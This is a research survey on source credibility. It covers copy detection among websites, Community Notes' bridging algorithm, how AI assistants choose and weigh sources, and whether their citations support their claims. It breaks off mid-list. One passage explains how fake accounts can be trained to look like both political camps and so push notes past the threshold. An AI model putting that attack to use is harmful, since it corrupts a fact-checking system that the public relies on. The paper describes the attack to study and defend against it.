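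A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. Copying is therefore much harder to detect in answers to "Is the water safe?" than in the exact figures of a laboratory report. Independent sources also share popular misconceptions, so an extension of the model treats common errors as weaker evidence of copying.

A program starts with no information about which answers are false, so here too it alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the copying, giving copies less weight each time it re-estimates the answers. To work out which of two sources copied the other, it compares the entries they share with the rest of each source's entries. A source whose shared entries are much more or less accurate than its others is probably the copier.

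A test of this used 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 books, often wrongly. Checked against the covers of 100 books, a plain vote got 71% of the author lists right, TruthFinder got 83%, and the method that modelled both copying and accuracy got 87%, or 89% when it also allowed for similar spellings. Being widely copied was not a sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most copied shops got 58%.

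This method resists crude fakes. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 false ones that copied all their data from one another couldn't overturn a single true entry. But six could overturn one when they copied only half of their other entries, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when the source they copied was right about everything else. Falsifying five entries this way took more than 700 false sources, so the easiest attack is again to be honest for a long time and then lie once.

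Checking 877 bookshops against each other for copying took about three minutes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sources, and in 2015 Google's researchers still called copy detection across billions of web sources an open problem. An assistant that has fetched ten pages has only 45 pairs to compare, but ten pages on one question may share too few facts to reveal copying, so the assistant would need the pages' wider history.

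### Agreement across political camps

Sources can also agree because they share an outlook, without any copying. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, gives special weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a simple majority decided which notes appeared until 28 February 2022. X then switched to a model that predicts the rating a person u will give to a note n as

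$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The baseline μ reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and i_u reflects how lenient this rater is. The product f_u f_n represents shared viewpoint, and is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's own intercept, i_n, captures the remaining helpfulness. The program searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values.

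Say the baseline is 0.2 and two raters both have a leniency of 0.05, but one has a viewpoint of +0.6 and the other of −0.6. The model might predict these ratings for two notes:

| Note | Intercept | Viewpoint | Rater at +0.6 | Rater at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The rater at +0.6 likes the notes equally. Only note B has support from both sides, and only its intercept is high.

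The model infers raters' viewpoints from who agrees with whom, and nobody labels the raters as left-wing or right-wing. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two sides camps. X uses one viewpoint number per person to avoid fitting noise, so the model could miss a division along another line, such as nationality.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X currently shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. The penalty on intercepts has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note, a harsher version of the one imaginary wrong claim in the beta formula. A note whose ratings average 0.6 above what baseline, leniency and viewpoint predict needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while one whose ratings average 0.5 above the prediction needs 36.

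Many notes never collect that many ratings. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average some 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, reports publishing 6%. Laprevotte found 178,783 unpublished notes that would clear the main threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they had. Among the older notes that were short of the threshold, 44% received no ratings from established raters after the first day. Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, which adds notes without adding raters.

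The notes that do appear seem to be good. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. But historically about 80% of a post's engagement came before its note. X added a second scoring model in late 2025 for notes with few ratings. As another remedy, Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those behind several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this added 35,945 notes, and notes that X also published appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner, a small saving on a delay of 26 hours.

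To fake agreement between camps, an attacker needs accounts in both. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, shows how to get them. An account's viewpoint depends only on its past ratings, so an attacker can choose a viewpoint and rate old notes as a person with that viewpoint would. In the paper's simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up spread across most of the range of viewpoints. The accounts then all rate the target note helpful, and the model counts this as agreement between the camps. Fewer than ten such ratings would move as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The analysis covers only the core formula. X also searches for groups of accounts that rate together, and its team has since added defences against this attack.

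Attackers can also suppress notes. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could keep helpful notes of their choice from appearing. Even without an attack, the model measures whether both camps find a note helpful, not whether it is true, so a correct note that one camp strongly dislikes stays hidden.

### Reliability tracking

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), published that December, proposes using language models to keep track records for politicians, pundits, companies and other public figures. Forethought imagines a browser tool that shows a person's record, by topic, beside what they say. It would work in four steps:

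1. Collect the person's past public statements.
2. Draw a sample of dated claims and sort them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. Have a language model score them: facts against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the person did.
4. Combine the scores into a rating for each type of claim, and let users inspect how it came about.

Forethought considers this more or less feasible today and says early prototypes exist. It estimates the cost at a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Scoring 500 claims at 5,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies charge) would take 2.5 million tokens, or $25 to $250 at the prices Forethought assumes elsewhere in the piece. That is too much to spend on checking one remark, but thousands of readers could share a single assessment.

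Rating a source by topic requires checking more claims. If a pundit is right 86% of the time, a random sample of 100 claims will usually estimate that rate to within about 7 percentage points. If the same 100 claims are split evenly among ten topics, the margin for each topic grows to about 22 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good source from a mediocre one.

One problem Forethought acknowledges is that public figures often speak vaguely. Its best guess at a solution is to average the score over the plausible meanings. If a mayor says the water will be safe "soon" and it takes ten days, the claim is false if "soon" means within a week and true if it means within a month. Averaging would give the mayor partial credit, which benefits people who avoid specific claims.

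Some facts are disputed. Forethought suggests marking such claims as controversial or letting users choose which sources count as correct. With the second option, two users could see opposite records for the same politician. Each record would show how far the politician agrees with sources the user already trusts, so it would be hard to treat it as a record of accuracy.

People would try to game the scores by making only safe claims or by deleting claims that turned out wrong. Forethought suggests tracking deletions and who makes interesting claims. A stricter version would score each claim against what other people were saying about the same question at the time, so an obvious prediction, such as sunshine in the Sahara, would earn no credit. Unreliable people could also attack the tool or launch a rival that rates them highly.

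They might also sue. Forethought recommends using a transparent method and stating clearly that the tool only reports what the method produces. NewsGuard's ratings received legal protection as opinions, but that protection may not cover a tool that tells readers a named person made 40 false statements. That looks much more like an assertion of fact, and one wrong entry could be enough to bring a claim.

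## How assistants choose and weigh their sources

A source rating or a track record can improve an answer only if the assistant uses it. The companies behind the main assistants publish little about how their products pick pages, so researchers mostly infer this from how the systems behave. They compare the pages an assistant cites with those a search engine lists, or they show a language model conflicting texts and change only the source names attached to them.

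### From the search index to the answer

An assistant that searches the web can cite only what the search returns, so the search engine's index (its stored copy of the web) and ranking limit which sources it can choose. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search tools and to Google and Bing. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 links on the first page of ordinary search results. Of all the websites returned, 38% appeared in both kinds of result and 37% only in AI answers. The shared sites were most often the search engine's top result.

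AI tools often split a question into several searches, each with its own results, and Zhang and colleagues think this explains much of the difference. They also found that the pages AI tools cite are somewhat easier to read. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its responses, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%.

Products differ in which sites they cite and how many. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), ChatGPT's search cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries and Google's AI Overviews cited it for 28%, while ordinary Google results included it for 81%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found an average of 14.7 sources per answer from ChatGPT and 7.3 from Gemini.

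Commercial deals may matter as well. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher, and gave them more of its results, than Google News or two rival models did. The audit can't show whether OpenAI favours its partners deliberately or whether the deals let its software read pages that other companies can't. A deal also doesn't guarantee prominence. The Guardian announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 but still featured less in the models' lists than in Google News that May.

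### What a source's name adds

The pages a model retrieves may disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the effect of the source's name in such conflicts. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and the like, and changed one fact at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions, such as two birth dates for one person. There was no right answer for a model to have learned. They also invented the sources, which were government offices and newspapers in made-up places, private individuals, and social media accounts with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

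They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Each model saw the two descriptions as tables and had to choose answer A or answer B. Let C be the two tables with no sources named, and C′ the same tables with source x above table A and source y above table B. The preference is the change in the probability of answer A once the sources have names:

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

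Say a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without names and 0.62 when A comes from a government office and B from a social media account. Its preference for the government office is then 12 percentage points. The subtraction removes any leaning towards one of the facts themselves. Models also tend to favour whichever option stands in a certain position, so Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. ("Preference" here means only this kind of regularity in a program's output.)

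Every model favoured a named source over the label "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. A larger circulation or more followers helped a source, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

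Repetition overturned this order. The team set a government office against social media in three ways and measured how far the models moved towards the social media version:

| What the model saw, besides the government's table | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different account | 33.9 points |
| The same account's table, printed twice | 30.0 points |
| One table, with two accounts named above it | 6.2 points |

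All 13 models switched to the social media version in the first two cases and stayed with the government version in the third. By Goldman's reasoning, a copy adds no evidence, but it moved the models about five times as far as the extra name did. If assistants behave the same way, a mistaken forum post about the boil notice could outweigh the water company's page just because the search returned the post twice.

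Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then retrained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to match a frozen copy of itself. With f_t as the frozen copy, f_s as the model in training, U as a prompt without repetition and R as the same prompt with one table repeated, the training minimised

$$0.2\,D\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

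where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the old answers where nothing repeats. The second pushes the model to give those same answers when something does.

Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55 (a 79.2% reduction) when a government office was set against an unnamed source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. It had trained only on newspapers and individuals, so the effect extended to new types of source. But the model also came to treat two accounts with a table each more like two names on one table, so it may have learned to discount independent second sources as well as copies. The test also used neat tables and did not let models reason before answering, so the figures may not apply to an assistant reading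 web pages.

### Famous names against better content

When sources have real names, a model's choices also reflect what it learned about those names in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers. The study gave each model two versions of a news story with the same meaning, attributed each to a different outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another, while the smallest models had weak preferences.

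The team then used coverage of 3,855 real events from AllSides, a site that presents left, centre and right-leaning articles on the same news. Models had to pick one of the three articles on each event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Swapping the names noticeably changed the choices, and models still picked right-leaning articles labelled with a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. An instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist picks.

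Prompts can still help, and telling a model what to look for seems to work better than telling it what to disregard. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano choose among Amazon sellers, it took the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to put price first and 48.4% of the time without that instruction.

The newest experiment measures how often such preferences lead models to choose a worse item. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. When items from different websites met the same requirements and were in the same position in the list, every model favoured some sites in all three areas. The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met an extra requirement. In cases where the model chose exactly one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from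 a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. The figure was 19% when both sites were neutral, and 2% when the better item came from the favoured site and the worse one from the disfavoured site.

Another language model used each item's title and a snippet to judge which requirements it met, so the "worse" item may have had merits that these didn't show. Song and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by swapping the source labels on a pair of items and keeping the text the same. All 12 models chose an item more often under the favoured name. For academic papers, the closest of the three areas to news, the difference was 9 to 21 points.

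The preferences seem to come from training, though not simply from how often a name appears beside words of praise. Khan and colleagues found that Fox News often appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training texts but still ranks low. Song and colleagues deliberately created a preference by training three models to pick the better of two products from invented shops, one of which had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. Models trained on a 50–50 split showed almost no preference, and similarly balanced training removed an existing preference for Amazon.

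### Audits of assistants in use

Laboratory tests show how a source's name can affect a model's choice, but the sources people see also depend on the search engine and any filters the company adds. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested four assistants through their ordinary websites. The team took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics, and put each claim to every assistant in six wordings. Three were written as if by a user checking the claim and three as if by a user who believed it. The team rated the cited sites mainly with data from Media Bias/Fact Check and left unrated sites out of the percentages.

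| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

At a rate of two bad sources in a hundred, an assistant that cites 20 at a time will include one fairly often. The war in Ukraine was among the worst topics. The four assistants cited disinformation sources about 130 times on it, and roughly three-quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The user's wording mattered less. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for the checker and 2.7% for the believer, a gap within the margin of error.

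GPT-5 switched automatically into a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. The share of credible sources was 85.8% in those conversations and 69.8% in the rest. Extra reasoning may have helped it discard weak pages. But because the switch was automatic, the questions that triggered it may have differed from the others to begin with.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded pages instead of publishers. They put 100 questions, from shopping to fact-checking, to 12 systems and scored the 3,996 pages that came back from 1 to 5 on eight criteria:

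- relevance
- factual accuracy
- neutrality
- freshness
- openness about ownership
- accountability of the author
- the site's authority
- clear layout

The first three count one and a half times as much as the others. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4 and the search tool Gensee with 81.8. Google's plain results came seventh with 79.9. Yiying Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, is affiliated with GenseeAI, which makes Gensee.

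A language model did the grading, guided by examples from 45 pages that two graduate students had marked. On those pages, its marks differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average, depending on the criterion. GPT-5's lead looks safe, but Gensee is only 0.3 points out of 100 ahead of GPT-4o, and that order could easily be chance. The paper's conclusion that good search can replace reasoning in the model calls for the same caution, because it rests on a DeepSeek model without reasoning scoring 76.0 with Gensee's search, while the reasoning version scored 75.8 with the search tool that had ranked last.

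GPT-5 thus ranks first in SourceBench but last in the table above, while Perplexity ranks tenth of 12 in SourceBench but first in the table. The two studies used different questions, assistant versions and criteria. For example, a well-kept page from an unrated publisher scores well in SourceBench but doesn't count in the percentages of Vykopal and colleagues. Ratings can also mislead when one site dominates. Gemini ranked lowest for credibility in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but 41% of its citations went to Wikipedia, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates slightly below the middle of its scale. These rankings don't show which assistant is most often right.

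Minici and colleagues asked three models for the latest news articles on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025, and compared the lists with Google News. Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini, though Gemini's shortfall could be due to chance. Describing the user as rich or poor, old or young, left-wing or right-wing made no significant difference.

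Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found a similar narrowing in over 24,000 real conversations. OpenAI's models gave 67% of their news citations to 20 outlets, including 23% to Reuters alone. They also had the highest share of high-quality outlets, 96%, according to Lin and colleagues' combined ratings. Concentrating citations on a few reputable outlets raises the average rating but leaves fewer chances for one outlet to catch another's mistake.

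### The dispute over political lean

Several studies find that assistants favour left-leaning outlets over right-leaning ones. In Yang's data, left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3% of news citations, depending on the AI company, and right-leaning outlets received 0.3% to 1.2%. Most citations went to centrist outlets. The labels are based on whether Democrats or Republicans share an outlet's links, so they describe its audience, not its articles. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude clearly favour the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and that Gemini does so less obviously.

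Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude showed more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. The assistants can still lean left on an absolute scale, because the comparison was with Google News, and Zhang and colleagues place Google's and Bing's own results left of centre.

People disagree about whether the tilt is a fault. If raters give right-leaning outlets lower marks, an assistant that picks well-rated outlets will pick few of them, and critics of the raters see those marks as biased. Article quality can't fully explain the tilt, because when the AllSides experiment swapped outlet names, the same text did better under a left-leaning or centrist name. Models also don't simply reproduce the raters' judgements. According to *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), they overrate or underrate outlets, compared with NewsGuard, in ways that depend on the outlet's politics.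 Settling the matter would require checking whether claims from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equal ratings are right equally often.

### Models as raters of outlets

A model that could judge outlets well might fill the gaps that professional raters leave. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* found that three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the outlets it calls unreliable. Agreement is weaker across a wider range of outlets. Yang and Menczer found a rank correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and those of human experts (cited in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, 2025). That correlation is within the range that Lin and colleagues found between sets of human ratings.

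*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models with experts and with the public on 47 American and German outlets. The models matched the experts well and the public less well. On American outlets they were closest to people on the centre-left. A model can agree with experts without being an independent rater, because its training data may have included verdicts from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, in which case it would be repeating them.

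A model's stated rating of a source is also an unreliable guide to how it will treat that source. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the choices showed. An auditor who relies only on a model's stated ratings could therefore misjudge which source it favors.

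### Giving the assistant an explicit score

Developers can also stop relying on the model's impressions and put a credibility score into the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply two numbers:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s)$$

Here sim(q, d) measures how closely document d matches query q in meaning, and λ(s) is a weight for the type of source. Suppose a forum post matches the resident's question about the water at 0.9 and the company's notice matches it at 0.7. With weights of 0.5 for forums and 1 for official notices, the scores are 0.45 and 0.70, so the notice ranks first.

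On 120 health documents, this raised the average number of good results in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6. It also let through fewer documents planted to mislead. The collection was small, and every document was labeled with its type of source. An assistant on the open web would often have to guess the type, and a dishonest site can be made to look like a clinic's.

*Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) grades sources from A to E, with F for those it cannot judge, and adds the two numbers instead:

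$$S = \alpha \cdot \text{sim} + \beta \cdot R, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Adding a page's relevance score to its source's score can rank an almost irrelevant page above a highly relevant one. With equal weights, an almost irrelevant page (0.1) from a perfect source (1.0) gets 0.55, while a highly relevant page (0.8) from a poor source (0.2) gets 0.50. Multiplying the scores gives 0.10 and 0.16, so the relevant page ranks higher. But multiplication also lets a very low source score push a page far down the ranking even when it holds the only correct answer.

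The scores can change over time. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises or lowers each source's score according to users' feedback on the system's answers. Such a system can score sources that no professional has rated, but fake accounts could submit false praise.

A system can also give the score to the model alongside the text, so the model can use it while writing. The form of the label then affects which sources the model favours. Khan and colleagues replaced journals' names with their h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite them, and all the models favoured higher values. Follower counts were less dependable, because some models favoured the source with fewer followers. Models also responded differently to "K years old" and "established in year Y", although both give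 the same information.

### Knowledge or prejudice?

In some ways the learned preferences look like knowledge. They change with the subject. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. Song and colleagues found that sites whose items meet users' requirements more often tend to get higher preference scores. When two reports conflict and nothing else is known, it is reasonable to believe the water company over an anonymous account, much as Goldman's novice relies on credentials.

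An assistant's general belief about a source should count for less as the evidence about the particular item improves. Song and colleagues noticed that when no price was visible, agents justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it is usually cheap. They then added the same acceptable price to both products, so that price was no longer a reason to prefer either one. Tulu-3-8B's rate of choosing the favoured shop fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, but Qwen3.5-27B's only fell from 96.4% to 93.6%. Perhaps Qwen3.5-27B had also learned something about the shop's delivery or quality; if not, it was choosing the shop for its name.

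Names are also an unreliable guide to who is speaking. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle. Impostors can exploit a weak link between a name and its owner. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but they add that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people on the margins are sometimes better informed than official sources. For example, a resident with brown tap water may be right about a fault days before the water company admits it.

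Preferring known sources is easiest to defend when an assistant is choosing which pages to open, because it has little more than each source's name and a snippet to go on. Once it has read the pages, the same preference can make it pass over the better one, such as a neighbourhood site's full copy of a boil-water notice.

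## Whether cited pages support the claims attached to them

A reliable page helps the reader only if it supports what the assistant writes. If an assistant writes that a town's water is safe and links to the water company's notice, the reader should find that statement in the notice. Researchers call this citation support or citation correctness, and they can measure it without knowing whether the notice is right, because an outdated page can fully support a false claim.

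### Recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) measured citation support in two ways. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that get it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim.

Take an answer with ten claims about the outside world and 12 citations. A checker finds that the citations fully back six of the claims, and that seven of the 12 citations support the claim beside them. Then

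$$\text{recall} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{7}{12} \approx 0.58$$

Recall and precision are each easy to inflate alone. An assistant that attached a hundred pages to every sentence would get high recall, because one of the pages would probably contain the fact, but its precision would be very low. If it cited one obvious fact correctly and left its other nine claims uncited, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.1.

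Some sentences need two cited pages to support them. If one page covers the northern districts and another the southern ones, neither alone fully supports a sentence about both. Liu and colleagues count both citations as supporting, because the two pages together cover the whole sentence.

They also treat each sentence as one claim, while many later studies split sentences into single facts. This changes the score a lot. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a sentence with four facts is fully supported only 66% of the time. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and 300 evaluation metrics and complained of inconsistent terminology, so two figures called "citation recall" may not be comparable.

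In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search tools and had 34 people check the answers. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. YouChat lowered the first average because it often gave no citations. Only 11.1% of its sentences were fully supported, compared with an average of 65% for the other three tools. Bing Chat had the highest share of citations that supported their sentence, 89.5%, but people rated its answers the least useful. It often copied sentences from the pages it cited, which guarantees support even when the sentence doesn't answer the question.

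In 2025, Wu and others still found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search were unsupported, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026).

### How far the judges agree

Liu and colleagues' checkers took about four minutes per answer. When three people checked the same 250 answers, pairs of them agreed at least 82% of the time. Most later studies use software instead of human checkers. Some use an entailment model, a small program trained to decide whether one text implies another. Others give a general language model the claim and the page and ask whether the page supports the claim.

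The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of assistant. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic judges on the same cited answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient to about 18% with the strictest. The team also tested the judges on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled.

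To see what such error rates do to a score, let p be the share of claims that really have support. If a judge accepts a share a of the supported claims and rejects a share b of the unsupported ones, it will report a support rate of

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The last column below applies this formula to an imaginary assistant whose citations support 70% of its claims.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Reported support if the truth is 70% |
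|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 77% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 35% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 22% |
| DeBERTa (entailment model) | 25% | 97% | 18% |

The strict judges rarely accept a bad citation, but they also reject at least half of the good ones. They must be less harsh on ordinary answers, because they flagged only 18% of them, so the scientific claims were probably harder to match to their pages. A judge's error rates on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

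Judges can also agree on how many claims are supported while disagreeing about which ones. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had two judges score 9,226 claims. One found support for 51% and the other for 52%, but they disagreed on a quarter of the individual claims. An average like this may be usable as a score for an assistant even when the judgments are too inconsistent to produce a usable list of its bad citations.

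Some comparisons between models and human annotators show better agreement. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini's classifications against three human annotators and measured agreement of 0.79 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But people also differ on borderline cases. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one of them had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Whether "may reduce" on a page supports "reduces" in an answer depends on how strict the reader is.

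Goo and colleagues accept that judges are imperfect and try to guarantee what share of bad citations a reviewer will catch. They collect citations that people have marked as unsupported and sort them by the judge's score. With 99 such citations and a target of 90%, the program flags every new citation that scores at or below the 90th lowest score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to rank in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, so the program catches it at least 90% of the time.

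The guarantee holds only if new bad citations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Readers are most likely to miss citations to pages that are on the right topic but don't support the claim, and a threshold set with obviously irrelevant passages caught just 37% of these.

### Working links, unsupported claims

The widest recent comparison of models is by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, who work at the accounting firm PwC. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program then extracted each claim with its link and applied three tests. It checked whether the link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it backed the claim's facts, numbers and dates. These are seven of the 14 models:

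| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page backs the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links worked in over 94% of cases for all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of claims. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline will nearly always be reassured but will learn little about whether the page supports the claim. Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. The three open-weight models produced a cited report for only 17–40% of the questions.

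The team also varied how many times two of the models could call their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17%. More than half of that drop came by the tenth call. Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic throughout. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages.

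Several choices in the method push the scores down, though. The judge gave a claim 0 if the page contradicted it, if the fact was absent, or if the judge was uncertain. A score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false, even though the paper calls the measure "factual accuracy".

How much of each page the judge saw also matters. For the topic test, the program cut pages to their first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper states no limit for the last test. If the program made the same cut there, the judge would have counted any fact further down a long page as absent. Goo and colleagues warn that judging only the start of a page can inflate failures several times over.

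The program assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not intended to cover. It also scored each claim against each cited page separately. A sentence that combines information from two pages would fail against both, whereas Liu and colleagues would count both citations as good. Separate scoring could explain part of the decline with more searching, because agents that read more pages probably write more sentences that combine them. Scoring each sentence against all its pages together would show how much of the decline remains.

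The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand but published no agreement rate, so readers can't use the formula above to correct the scores. The search experiment may also have used a small sample. Opus 4.6's percentages at 50 calls would fit a sample of 49 citations, which would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. GPT-5.4's drop is too large for sampling error to explain, but the exact shape of either curve is uncertain.

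### Support from a page the answer doesn't cite

Evidence from real conversations suggests that many failures are misplaced or missing links. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through the companies' APIs. They split answers that used web search into individual claims and looked for support for each one.

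The citation right after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, depending on the product. Other links in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14–53% of claims had support only in pages the search returned but the answer didn't cite. That left at least 15–20% with no support in any page the search returned.

These last claims were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims backed by the citation beside them. People agreed with the automatic verdicts on support 93% of the time. But a different model evaluated each company's answers, usually a small one from the same company, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the four products.

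### Where errors enter a team of models

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced faulty citations back through three deep research agents: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four errors, which the boil-water notice can illustrate:

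- *Hallucination:* the notes report clean tests in the northern districts, and the next model writes that the whole town's water is clean.
- *Uncited input reliance:* the model repeats something from a note that had no link.
- *Uncited output:* the note had a link, and the model leaves it out.
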